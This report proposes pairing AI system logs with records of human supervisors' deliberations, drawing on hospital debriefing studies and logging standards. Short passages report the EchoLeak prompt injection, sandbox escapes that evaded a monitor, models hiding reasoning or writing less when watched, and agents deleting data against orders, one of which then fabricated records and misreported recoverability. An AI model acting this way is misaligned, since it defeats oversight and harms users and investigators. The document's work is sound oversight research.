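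Satisfaction is also a poor measure of learning. Edelson, Litzinger and colleagues (2008), in *Improving In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Process and Outcomes With Performance Debriefing*, surveyed trainee doctors on cardiac-arrest teams at a Chicago hospital before and after a month in which the doctors reviewed data from real resuscitations. Afterwards, 33 of 40 said the sessions had improved their understanding of the guidelines, but only 21 of the 40 (53%) could give the recommended depth for chest compressions, up from 40% beforehand. They learned more about defibrillation, where correct answers rose from 38% to 93%, a difference between topics that a survey of opinions alone would not have shown.

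### Checklist scores in Dallas

Several studies from UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas do not prove that recorders improve care, though they are easy to misread that way. In *The Operating Room Black Box*, Al Abbas, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) scored two parts of the safety checklist, the time-out and a closing discussion at the end of surgery, in 3,879 operations. The hospital changed its policy after nine months. The score for holding the closing discussion then rose from 81% to 85%, and the score for its quality rose from 66% to 71%. The abstract also reports team engagement of 98% before the change and 88% after, yet counts this as an improvement, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

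The recorder measured the improvement, which followed a policy change. If recordings had prompted the new policy, they would have contributed to the improvement, but the study did not test whether they had prompted it. It also had no comparison group, so something else that changed over those 18 months could explain the result.

*Using OR Black Box Technology to Determine Quality Improvement Outcomes* (2024) describes a later trial of training, apparently at the same hospital. In it, 163 staff took part in 15-minute practice sessions on the checklist, and researchers used recorders to score 1,570 real operations. During the training period, surgeons who had practised scored 84% for the quality of the closing discussion, against 79% for those who had not. Time-out scores did not differ. The surgeons who took part may already have been keener on the checklist. Before the training, teams scored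 66.9% for holding the closing discussion, well below the 85% that followed the policy change. The earlier gain may have faded, or the scoring may have changed.

*Impact of team performance on the surgical safety checklist on patient outcomes* (Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues, 2024) is the only one of these studies to look at patients. It compared checklist scores with medical records for 4,581 patients. Higher scores went with slightly lower odds of death (an odds ratio of 0.96) and a stay about 0.02 days shorter. These are only associations, because the study did not test the effect of any change. Teams may do the checklist properly when an operation is straightforward and rush it when the patient is very ill.

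The problem is clearest with the closing discussion. Better scores for it were also associated with lower mortality and fewer intensive care admissions, even though it takes place when the operation is nearly over. The discussion might help by improving the handover to the ward. But a team whose patient is deteriorating has good reason to skip it and go straight to intensive care, which would produce the same association even if the discussion had no effect.

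Later accounts describe this association as an effect. Siegel and colleagues write that greater adherence "resulted in improved postoperative patient outcomes". Surgical Safety Technologies, which makes the recorder, lists "reduced ICU admissions" among the benefits on a marketing page, *Maximize compliance with your surgical safety checklist*. Risch, Hügelmann and colleagues write in *The OR black box in urology* (2026) that the 2025 review "confirmed value" in areas including patient safety and cost efficiency. On cost, the review itself notes that nobody had assessed whether comparing operating times against a benchmark made operations faster.

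Even if checklist use improves, patient outcomes may not. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the checklist's introduction, found a significant fall in deaths in only four of the 18 studies that reported them, and a rise in one. Complications fell in ten of 20. Better teamwork in general looks somewhat more promising. *Impact of surgical non-technical skills on clinical outcomes* covers 21 studies of skills such as leadership and communication, 12 of which reported significant improvements.

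### Live feedback on Long Island

A randomised study at Long Island Jewish Medical Center in New York gives better evidence that reviewing video can change what teams do. In 2013, the hospital put cameras in 23 operating rooms and hired Arrowsight, a video-auditing company that also funded the study. Its auditors checked blurred, silent video of each room every two minutes.

To pass a stage of the checklist, the surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist had to read from a yellow card at the right point in the operation, pay attention, and take at least 60 seconds for the time-out or 30 seconds for any other stage. The hospital measured pass rates for two months and then retrained everyone. From November to February, it randomly assigned some rooms to receive feedback within minutes, through text messages and screens in the corridors. The cameras kept running in the other rooms, but staff there got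 no feedback. After that, all the rooms received feedback.

| Checklist stage | Passed before retraining | Rooms with feedback | Rooms without feedback | Later, with feedback in all rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 25% | 64% | 40% | 91% |
| Time-out | 16% | 84% | 63% | 95% |
| Sign-out | 32% | 66% | 51% | 84% |

(The study's abstract gives 77% instead of 63% for time-outs without feedback, but 63% fits the reported odds ratio of 3.37 much better.)

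Feedback clearly helped, since the time-out pass rate rose by 22 percentage points more in rooms that received it, and chance alone decided which rooms did. But the rate rose by 46 points even in rooms without feedback, and retraining probably explains much of that rise. Staff also moved between rooms and may have taken better habits from rooms with feedback to rooms without it, in which case the comparison understates the effect of feedback.

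The study could also have exaggerated the effect in another way. When a team failed a stage, a manager alerted the room so that the team could repeat it correctly. If the auditors counted the repeat as a pass, teams with feedback had two chances to pass, while the others had one.

Without sound, the auditors could not tell whether a team had discussed every item, such as the patient's allergies, or had only stood attentively around the card. The trial also provides no evidence about patient outcomes. In the 6,580 operations, no surgeon operated on the wrong patient or body part and no team left an object inside a patient, but the researchers had expected such events to be too rare to serve as an outcome. Goldberg, a former executive who has written about the method, credits it with reducing surgical infections, but the trial did not measure them.

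The hospital also aimed to shorten the gap between operations. Feedback cut the gap from 48 to 41 minutes for scheduled cases but had no effect on unscheduled ones, and the difference across all cases was not statistically significant.

### Cardiac-arrest teams and their defibrillators

The Chicago study by Edelson and colleagues comes closer to a paired record, because it combined a machine's instructions with what people did next. The hospital's defibrillator measured each chest compression and breath during a resuscitation, and gave a spoken instruction to compress deeper if the rescuer pressed too lightly. It stored these instructions on the same timeline as the rescuer's movements, so a reviewer could see whether anyone had responded, but it did not record what the team said.

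From March 2006 to February 2007, trainees met weekly for 45 minutes to review two to four of the previous week's cases. One slide shows 20 seconds in which the defibrillator repeatedly prompted the rescuer for deeper compressions and the rescuer did not respond. Edelson and colleagues compared 123 patients from that year with 101 from an earlier period, when teams used a similar defibrillator with the same spoken instructions but held no such meetings.

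| Measure | Before the meetings | With the meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Average compression depth | 44 mm | 50 mm |
| Breaths given per minute (8 to 10 recommended) | 18 | 13 |
| Time without compressions | 20% | 13% |
| Median pause before a shock | 16.0 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Circulation restored | 45% | 59% |
| Survived to leave hospital | 8.9% | 7.4% |

Every measure improved except survival, shown in the last row. Only about nine patients survived in each period, far too few to show whether the meetings helped or harmed. Survival in such patients also depends on many things besides the resuscitation.

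The teams' behaviour changed, but it is less certain that the discussions caused this. New international guidelines, published shortly before the meetings began, lowered the recommended number of breaths. But the teams' compressions also improved in depth and rate, and the guidelines did not change the recommendations for either, so they can't easily explain all of the improvement.

Edelson and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the 31 resuscitations that took place before each month's first meeting, and the results barely changed. If the discussions had produced most of the benefit, those 31 cases should have had worse results, and excluding them should have increased the apparent benefit. The researchers suggest that trainees took more care because they knew colleagues would review their performance. If so, the meetings worked partly through the Hawthorne effect, and a hospital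 might get some of the benefit just by announcing them. The maker of the defibrillator paid for the study.

Doctors treating children then tested a similar approach on a larger scale. NHLBI's *Improving Outcomes After Pediatric Cardiac Arrest (ICU-RESUS)*, which describes the trial, reports that combining bedside practice with debriefing after cardiac arrests had already improved survival at one hospital. The trial's protocol, *Improving outcomes after pediatric cardiac arrest*, suggests that earlier debriefings may have failed to save lives because they included only the staff who had attended the emergency. The new programme also included their colleagues.

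*Effect of Physiologic Point-of-Care Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Training on Survival* (Sutton, Wolfe and colleagues, 2022) reports the result from 18 intensive care units. Two hospitals used the programme throughout, two never used it, and six switched to it at randomly chosen times. Of the children treated under the programme, 53.8% survived with good brain function, compared with 52.4% of the others. After adjustment, the difference could plausibly have been anything from 5 percentage points worse to 11 better. The trial doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit, but it failed to reproduce the single hospital's success. Each unit held only one debriefing a month, which may have been too few.

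None of these studies isolates what the machine's data adds to a discussion. *Data-informed debriefing for cardiopulmonary arrest* (Cheng, Davidson and colleagues, 2023) came closest, using simulated emergencies at a children's hospital in Calgary. Twenty teams of four each treated a mannequin for ten minutes, debriefed for up to 20 minutes and then treated another. Half of the teams, chosen at random, saw the defibrillator's measurements during the debriefing, while the rest discussed the same tasks from memory.

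In the second emergency, teams that had seen their data gave compressions of the right depth and speed 79% of the time, against 54% for the others. However, the teams with data had also done better in the first emergency, 64% to 48%. After adjusting for that, the researchers put the benefit at about 12 percentage points. Teams with data also paused for less time around each shock, but they were not significantly quicker to start compressions, give the first shock or give adrenaline.

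Those results suggest that data helps most with things people can't judge for themselves, such as whether they are pressing 4 or 5 centimetres deep. But the debriefings with data also used a new guide with targets and teaching points, so the guide may explain part of the benefit. The second emergency followed immediately, so the trial doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

A planned trial in Dallas may provide better evidence on operating-room recorders. According to the University of Wisconsin Department of Surgery's *UW and University of Texas Southwestern Surgery Team Up on Study*, UT Southwestern now has recorders in all 37 of its operating rooms. UT Southwestern's trial registration, *Developing Strategies for Implementation and Use of the Operating Room Black Box*, describes a plan to build virtual training from the data and compare staff who receive it with a control group.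 The trial was not yet recruiting in March 2026. It will test one use of the recordings, and the hospital has no unrecorded operations for comparison because every room has a recorder.

### From a recording to a lasting change

Before a recording can improve anything, somebody has to select part of it, work out what it shows and discuss it with people who can act. They then have to change something and check whether the change worked. The process can fail at any of these steps.

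What an organisation can learn depends on which recordings it selects for review. The slides in Chicago concentrated on poor technique and on treatments such as shocks, both of which are easy to find in a defibrillator's data. A bad assumption produces no such signal, so software that searches an AI operations team's calls for raised voices or long outages would miss a quiet two-minute conversation in which an engineer and a colleague agree that accounts must keep its own backup. Reviewing only failures also hides how often the same assumption did no harm. A random sample of ordinary shifts would help with both problems, but most of it would be dull to review.

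Measures that analysts can score consistently tend to be less informative. The Long Island auditors judged four visible signs, which different people can score similarly but which reveal little about what a team understood. The Toronto analysts counted errors, which are more meaningful, but such counts vary so much between studies that Siegel and colleagues could not combine them reliably. For an AI team, measuring how long an engineer took to approve a request is easy. Deciding whether the engineer understood it requires judgment, and two analysts may disagree.

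A discussion can reach too few people. Six to ten trainees attended each Chicago meeting. At Stanford, where staff watch short clips together, attendance grew from about 40 to more than 400, according to the recorder maker's summary of *Developing a Video-based Multidisciplinary Review Rounds of Critical Events in the OR* (Forrester, Gostic and colleagues, 2026). A larger audience spreads a lesson more widely, but people may be less willing to admit mistakes in front of it. The timing of feedback also matters. The Long Island teams heard about a failure while they could still correct it, but the Amsterdam teams usually waited almost three weeks.

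Even a good discussion may produce only a resolution to be more careful. In Chicago, trainees joined the resuscitation teams for a month at a time, so much of what they learned left with them. Changes to equipment and procedures last longer. Forrester and colleagues credit the Stanford meetings with a new emergency procedure for severe bleeding, a revised process for scanning blood, and "hard stops" in the handling of tissue samples, which prevent staff from continuing until they complete a step. An AI team could similarly change its approval screen to show when the last backup was made, which would help engineers who had never heard of the original incident.

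Hospitals seem to neglect the final check of whether their changes worked, although recorders are well suited to it. The summary of the Stanford programme lists changes and attendance but gives no figures on whether staff now lose fewer instruments or respond faster to bleeding. In Dallas, researchers later found low scores for the closing discussion. If those scores mean that the earlier gain faded, the hospital could have noticed by continuing to look at its own data.

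Detecting a problem achieves little unless someone follows up on it. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board in May and again in June, but nobody stopped the agents from communicating either time. More recordings would have helped only if someone with the authority to act had reviewed them in time.

### A fair trial for teams that run AI systems

Almost every AI system already keeps logs, so a trial of paired records should compare reviews that use logs and interviews with reviews that also use the deliberation record. Both groups would need equally skilled discussion leaders, the same guide and the same amount of time. Otherwise the result would be as hard to interpret as that of the Calgary trial, which introduced a guide and the data together.

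The cheapest version of this study would use staged incidents. Engineers would supervise an AI agent in a simulation where the researchers control what appears on the screen. In some runs, the agent would give false information. In others, it would give correct information that is easy to misread, or pressure the engineers to accept a risk they understood. Immediately afterwards, each engineer would privately write down what they had understood and why they had acted. These notes would be fallible, but much less so than an interview weeks later. Separate groups of investigators, chosen at random, would then try to explain each incident with or without the deliberation record. The main measure would be how often they identified the right cause.

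That version would test whether the extra record improves a diagnosis. To find out whether it makes operations safer, researchers would need working teams, and three groups of them:

| Group | What the company records | What reviews use |
|---|---|---|
| Logs only | AI system logs | Logs and interviews |
| Locked recordings | Logs and staff conversations | Logs and interviews; nobody opens the conversations except after a serious incident |
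| Paired record | Logs and staff conversations | Logs, interviews and conversations |

Comparing the first two rows would show how being recorded affects people, and comparing the last two would show what reviewing the conversations adds. The Chicago study could not separate these effects. Researchers should assign whole teams at random, since colleagues on the same rota share habits, and avoid moving engineers between groups.

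The hardest problem in testing whether recordings improve learning is that serious incidents are rare. Suppose one occurs in two of every 1,000 shifts and paired records would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 23,500 shifts in each group. With twelve teams in each group, each working three shifts a day, that would take almost two years.

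Planted tests would give a quicker answer. The system would occasionally ask an engineer to approve something that looks routine but contains a mistake, such as deleting a dummy storage volume that has no backup. Staff would know that the tests happen but not when, and managers would have to agree never to use the results against anyone. If teams normally catch 60% of these requests, detecting a rise to 75% would take about 152 requests per group.

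The number needed would be higher, because requests handled by the same team are not independent. The standard correction is to multiply by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per team and ρ measures how alike a team's results are. With ten requests per team and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, which brings each group to about 220 requests, or 22 teams. Few companies have the 66 on-call teams needed for all three groups, so several companies would probably have to take part.

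Planted tests measure alertness to one kind of mistake, so the trial would need other outcomes too. Useful ones include the time from a first warning to somebody pausing the system, how often a known type of failure recurs, and how many agreed changes are still in place after six months. Researchers should measure all of these using sources that every group has. If they counted near misses from recorded conversations, the paired-record group would appear to have more simply because its conversations were recorded. A rise in voluntary reports would also be ambiguous, since people could be making more mistakes or reporting them more honestly.

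The researchers should publish their main measure in advance and have people who don't know which group a team belongs to score the results. The researchers should also be independent of whoever sells the recording system. The trial would have to run long enough for staff to stop noticing the recorder, which can take months.

Researchers should also check whether recording causes harm. They could anonymously survey engineers in every group about whether they had kept a doubt to themselves or moved a conversation to a private phone. They could also compare how many people left each team and how many hours the reviews took. If they measured only how many bad requests teams caught, they could judge the paired record a success even if it had made engineers less willing to question a colleague.

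## What a paired record should contain

Deciding what a paired record should contain is easier if we start with what an investigator will need to find out: what the AI system did, what it showed people, what they understood, what else they could have done, and why they chose as they did. The investigator must also be able to put these events in order and check whether anyone has changed the record. Storing everything the software can capture would produce an enormous archive that might still lack essential information.

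### The machine half

For telemetry, the most useful guide is the framework by Ezell and colleagues, which starts from the possible causes of an incident and matches each kind of record to the causes it can be used to test. System factors are causes that exist before the agent starts a job, such as flawed training data, a badly written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or faults in the scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools). Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as a vague request or a web page containing hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes during the job, such as misunderstanding a request.

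| Record | Causes it can test |
|---|---|
| System prompt and scaffolding logs | System |
| Users' prompts and outside information given to the agent | Contextual |
| Reasoning traces, responses, actions, times and identifiers | All three |
| System documentation, change logs and code | System |
| Model settings and access to the model | All three, mainly by rerunning the incident |
| Tools' versions, permissions, state and errors | Contextual |

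Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let an email with hidden instructions make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. Public accounts establish that the software failed to filter the email, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for a genuine request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. An activity log would show exactly what the model received, and a reasoning trace might distinguish the two explanations.

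The activity log does not include some facts about tools, so the framework also calls for a description of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, and of how the agent got access. For example, investigators would ask different questions about an agent that used a password its supervisor gave it than about one that created its own account.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) explains that an agent's instructions in a test come from the task, the scaffolding and the model's provider, so it can be difficult to work out exactly what the agent saw. The simplest remedy is to save the complete text that the model received at each step.

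Agents on long jobs often replace older text with a summary to save space. AI Investigations, a website for people who investigate AI incidents, describes an agent that deleted large numbers of emails from the inbox of a Meta alignment director in February 2026, despite an instruction not to act. The usual explanation is that a summary had dropped the instruction, but this is the user's own reconstruction and nobody else has examined it. Copies of the text from before and after the summary would have shown whether it was correct.

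The framework includes very little about the people supervising the agent. Two of the four levels in the aviation system it draws on, organisational influences and unsafe supervision, have no clear equivalent among the framework's three categories. If an engineer misreads a correct alert and lets the agent continue, the mistake doesn't fit any of them. The framework also recommends anonymised user identifiers, which protect members of the public but could hide which engineer approved an action. Ezell and colleagues set out to explain agents' failures, so this is a limit of scope more than an error, but an organisation that followed their list exactly would have only the AI half of a paired record.

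### How far to trust a reasoning trace

Reasoning traces can help test all three kinds of cause, but they are becoming less reliable. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring because it made traces harder to manipulate. By December, AISI's tests suggested the opposite. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

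According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. The result suggests that a short trace no longer shows that a model did little reasoning, although the test used mathematics problems rather than plans to misuse a tool.

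Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out without being told to.

Another test used a monitor that was given an agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Logging actions instead is therefore not enough to solve the problem of unreliable traces.

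Recording may also change what the trace contains. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, which roughly parallels the Hawthorne effect in staff. OpenAI researchers expect the general problem to grow. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and that some later training can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can catch a model.

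AISI still considers monitoring useful. Compared with a live monitor, an investigator has more time and can check the trace against other records, which is how the METR and Redwood team found the falsified transcripts. A trace is fairly strong evidence of a harmful plan if it describes one that the agent then carried out, but the absence of a plan from the trace is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

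Asking the agent for an explanation afterwards is even riskier. AI Investigations advises against doing this in the first hours and calls an agent's statements about itself "artifacts, not testimony". It recommends rerunning the incident and reporting how often the behaviour recurs. If an agent deletes the wrong file in 30 of 100 reruns, the investigator knows that the situation tends to produce the error, but still can't be sure what caused it the first time.

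### The human half

No amount of telemetry will show what supervisors understood, so the deliberation record needs its own list of fields.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Who could have acted? | Everyone in the room, call or channel, when they joined and left, and who had authority to pause the system |
| What could they see? | The text and figures on each person's screen, including any changes |
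| What did they tell one another? | Speech, messages and calls in the original words |
| What else could they have done? | The options they considered |
| What did they decide? | The decision, who made it and when, even if they decided to do nothing |
| Why? | The reason, the facts they relied on and when they checked them |
| Did anyone disagree? | Objections and doubts, and how colleagues answered them |

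The record should show who was in charge, because a log of who was present doesn't. In OpenAI's account of 27 June, staff "advised" letting the evaluation run, which leaves it unclear who had authority. The record should also keep what the software displayed on screen, not only the data behind it, because a page can round a number or push a warning below the visible area.

Decisions to do nothing are the easiest to lose, because pausing an agent creates a log entry but leaving it running may not. One solution is to make staff close every serious alert by choosing either "pause" or "continue", so that both choices leave a record. The software should also log how long the alert was open.

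A model essay published by ComplexDiscovery argues that a log with no field for uncertainty can't record any, so people who read it later will sincerely report that there was none. The essay is about agents, but the point applies equally to staff disagreement. Adding a box for objections only partly solves the problem, because staff may write "none" out of habit, much as nurses in Copenhagen ticked off checks that the team had not carried out aloud. It might work better to have staff write down what would change their minds. An entry such as "pause if any duplicate payments appear" takes a few words and is hard to write without thinking about the risk.

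Dubois and colleagues say that to interpret chatbot logs, an analyst needs to know, among other things, whether users knew they were being recorded. A deliberation record should also state whether staff knew, because silence from people who knew a microphone was on may mean something different from silence in a private call.

### Joining the two halves

Each alert, agent run and decision needs an identifier that appears in both the AI system's logs and the record of the team's discussion. Without one, a message that reads "let it run" could refer to either of two alerts that a busy team is handling at once. Staff shouldn't have to type the identifier. The software can post each alert to the team's chat channel with its identifier attached, and people can reply beneath it. For a call, they can start the recording from the alert page, which adds the identifier to the recording.

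The record also needs the exact version of the model, its instructions and its tools. As ComplexDiscovery's model essay points out, some logs show only that a service answered, not which model version it used. If the provider updates the model the next day, an investigator might unknowingly rerun the incident on a different one. Staff procedures need version numbers too, because an engineer who followed the procedure in force at the time may look careless to someone reading a version the company rewrote after the accident.

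Times are harder to get right. Every system should use the same time zone and synchronise with the same source, and the organisation should regularly measure and store the remaining clock error. Properly synchronised computers usually agree to well within a second, so large errors tend to come from a misconfigured server, a device that has been offline or a note someone timed from a wall clock.

When two events are recorded by different clocks, an investigator can be certain of their order only if the recorded gap between them is larger than the clocks' maximum errors added together. For example, a 40-second gap establishes the order if the clocks may be wrong by up to 5 and 10 seconds, but not if they may be wrong by up to 30 and 15 seconds.

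A paired record should contain the times when each message was sent, delivered and opened. A colleague may send a warning at 9:00 that doesn't reach the engineer's phone until 9:03, and the engineer may open it at 9:10. If the record keeps only the time the warning was sent, the engineer appears to have ignored it for ten minutes.

### An invented incident

Suppose a ferry company cancels a sailing and uses an AI agent to refund the passengers. An operator and a finance manager are on call, both at home. The operator watches the agent and can pause it. The finance manager decides whether large payments may continue, but cannot see the alert page. In the timeline below, the log and the chat service have accurate clocks.

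| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20:30:00 | Log | The agent starts run R-88 and begins paying refunds |
| 21:04:00 | Log | Alert A-17 reports refunds at four times the usual rate |
| 21:04:40 | Log | The operator opens the alert page, which shows 0 duplicate payments |
| 21:05:30 | Chat | The operator writes that the cancelled sailing probably explains the rate |
| 21:06:20 | Chat | The manager asks whether there are any duplicates |
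| 21:06:50 | Chat | The operator answers that there are none |
| 21:07:30 | Log | The figure on the open page changes from 0 to 140, with no sound or highlight |
| 21:07:40 | Chat | The manager writes that the agent can continue |
| 21:10:20 | Log | The operator clicks "continue" |
| 21:40:00 | Log | The bank's daily limit stops the run, after 3,100 passengers have received two refunds |

An investigator with only the logs would probably blame the operator. The page had shown 140 duplicates for almost three minutes when the operator clicked "continue", so it looks as if the operator ignored a correct warning or never read it.

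The manager asked the right question in the chat and received a reassuring answer, yet thousands of people got two refunds. An investigator who read only the chat might reasonably conclude that the page had failed to detect the duplicates and had misled the operator.

The two records together show that both explanations are wrong. The page did detect the duplicates, and the operator's answer was correct when given, 40 seconds before the figure changed. The manager approved the run ten seconds after the change, relying on the old figure, and the operator clicked "continue" almost three minutes after the change. Retraining the operator to read alerts or rewriting the duplicate detector would not have fixed this problem. The company should make the page highlight such changes and show the current figure beside the "continue" button, and should have the operator check the figure again after receiving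 approval.

Suppose the chat service's clock had been two minutes slow. The timeline would look the same, but every message would really have been sent two minutes later than recorded. The operator would have reported no duplicates at 21:08:50, 80 seconds after the page began showing 140. That would mean the operator had misread the page or answered without looking, and most of the responsibility would shift from the page's design to the operator. The error would not be visible in the timeline, because the manager's approval would still have come before the click, at 21:09:40.

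An event recorded in both the chat and the software's log would reveal the clock error. If the software had also posted alert A-17 to the chat channel, a slow chat clock would have stamped that post at about 21:02, two minutes before the alert was raised. The investigator could then correct every message by the same amount. Aircraft investigators use radio transmissions similarly. One shared event gives the error only at that moment, but several spread over a shift would also show whether the clock was drifting.

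Even the complete record does not show whether the operator looked at the page again before clicking. The operator may have missed the change, or noticed it and assumed the manager's approval covered it. Only the operator can say which happened, but the investigator now knows what to ask and can check parts of the answer.

### Protecting the record

Neither the agents nor the staff whose work the record describes should be able to alter it. AI Investigations describes a July 2025 case in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite an order to freeze all changes. The agent then wrongly said that nobody could restore the data, and it fabricated records. The site advises investigators to establish early whether an agent could write to its own record.

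People can also alter the record, since many chat services let users edit or delete their messages. The archive should keep the original message and any later versions, with the time of each change. Someone who notices a mistake should correct it by adding a new entry. A separate team should control the storage, using accounts that neither the agents nor the on-call staff can access.

The storage system can enforce this rule and still delete recordings on schedule to protect privacy. It can lock each record for the retention period, delete it automatically at the end, and keep a short note of what it deleted and when. A legal hold or a serious alert would extend the lock.

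The record should list its own gaps. A silent hour could mean that nobody spoke, the microphone failed or the team had moved to a private call. If the recorder adds an entry every minute to confirm that it is working, an investigator can at least rule out a failure. The list should also cover outages, withdrawn consent and anything the organisation removed before handing the record over.

Responders can accidentally destroy telemetry, because shutting down an agent may erase its working memory. AI Investigations suggests revoking the agent's passwords, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and only then shutting it down. This sequence comes from an early draft that the site's maintainer based on public cases, and according to the site, no standard yet exists for preserving an agent's state. The sequence seems sensible when the earlier steps stop the harm. But if an agent is still moving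 money after responders revoke its passwords, they should shut it down and accept the loss of evidence.

### What existing rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, the logs must help people detect risks, track the system's performance after release and monitor its use. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their bodies, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database used for comparison, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

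Few laws require an AI system's log to identify the people who checked its work, as that last item does. In most cases, the Act requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, so the log should contain two names. But the minimum list does not include what the two people saw, how long they looked or whether either had doubts. If both confirm a false match within three seconds, the log could contain everything on the list and an investigator could still be unable to tell whether they had been careless. Like the duty to keep logs, Article 12 has been postponed until at least December 2027.

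UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. The car must record when the system switches on or off, why it switched off, when it prompts the driver to take over, and when the driver overrides it. The recorded times must be accurate to within a second, and a paired record also needs a stated clock error. These data settle whether the system or the driver was in control, which is often the first dispute after a crash. In Tempe, such a record would have shown that the system was driving until the last instant, but not that the operator was looking down.

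The draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging for AI systems in general. Its European edition, CEN/CLC/JTC 21's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), groups the events that should trigger a log entry into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, which includes manual interventions and audits. According to VDE's summary, the required information covers error messages, notifications to users, escalation, recovery steps and, where privacy permits, users' identities. Such a log would show that somebody had escalated an alert and, if identities were recorded, who it was.

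The emphasis on interventions could leave out decisions not to act, though. A team that looks at an alert and decides to leave the agent running, as in the ferry example, may not count as having intervened, so an organisation that adopts the standard should log that decision too. The draft's introduction also warns that developers often can't know which events matter until a system is in use, which is a good reason to review the list of fields after a few months.

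ISO/IEC 24970 may still change. In June, Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, noted that neither it nor its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was final. ComplexDiscovery reports that ISO/IEC 24970 entered its final ballot on 28 August. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 25870, sets out the minimum information for describing an AI incident in a report. According to NIST, the US standards agency, that standard does not cover who should report an incident or when.

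None of these rules would produce a full deliberation record. They come closest on identity and control, which software can log automatically. Reasons and dissent are harder to record, because someone has to say them or write them down.

### Three ways to record the human half

An organisation can record audio continuously, capture the chat and calls staff already use, or have staff write a short entry for each important decision.

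| Design | Main costs | Strongest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous audio | Staff resistance, privacy and time to review | What people said, including doubts nobody would write down | Misses silent work and is slow to search |
| Captured chat and calls | Connecting several services and controlling access | What people told one another, in their own words and with exact times | Misses talk in person and on private phones |
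| Written decision log | A few minutes of staff time per decision | Who decided, what the options were and why | The writer chooses what to include |

Continuous audio takes much more work to review than to record and store. The Hugging Face incident lasted roughly two months, and recording one room for that long would produce about 1,440 hours of sound. One person listening for eight hours a day would need 180 working days to hear it all. Software can skip silence and transcribe the rest, but it may get technical terms wrong and mix up speakers who talk at the same time. Investigators would normally listen only to the minutes around each alert, which works if they already know which alerts mattered.

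Chat logs are easier to search than audio recordings, and most organisations that supervise agents remotely already store them. They still have to export the logs from several services, add identifiers, align the clocks and decide who may read them. In the ferry example, microphones in the two homes would have recorded little except typing, while the chat contained all the evidence about what the pair told each other.

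A decision log takes the least staff time. If an entry takes two minutes and a team has ten serious alerts a week, the log takes 20 minutes a week. For the ferry company, the entry might have read: "A-17, R-88. Considered pausing. Manager approved continuing because of the cancelled sailing and no duplicates at 21:06. Pause if any appear. No objections." With the telemetry, this entry would have been enough to find the cause, provided the operator gave the time of the check. Writing "Pause if any appear" might also have prompted the operator to look at the page again.

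The deliberation log's weakness is that the staff who write it have a stake in how they appear. A team under pressure to finish a release may write down a technical reason and leave out the deadline. Staff should therefore write the entry before they close the alert, and the system should lock it immediately, because an entry written the next morning may already reflect what happened overnight.

Continuous audio recording suits a control room, such as one where operators supervise an AI system that helps run a power grid. The operators sit together, speak aloud and work fixed shifts, and many control rooms already record their telephone and radio lines. The company could place microphones at the operators' desks and leave the break room unrecorded.

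For most uses of AI in a hospital, a written log is better than a recording. Staff move between rooms, and almost everything they say near a patient is private. They are also used to writing down their reasons in medical records. A doctor could add a sentence explaining why they rejected an AI system's reading of a scan, or why they accepted one that a colleague had questioned. The form should require a written reason, because a ticked box would prove very little. Operating rooms are an exception, since the team works together for a limited time and some hospitals already have recorders there.

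A distributed laboratory team should save its chat messages, record its work calls, and write an entry for each serious alert. Its members already discuss most of their work in writing, so the archive would show what they knew and when, and the entry would identify who made the decision. Neither would capture a conversation on a private phone, but the entry would have to include a reason for the decision, which investigators could compare with the logs and later interviews.
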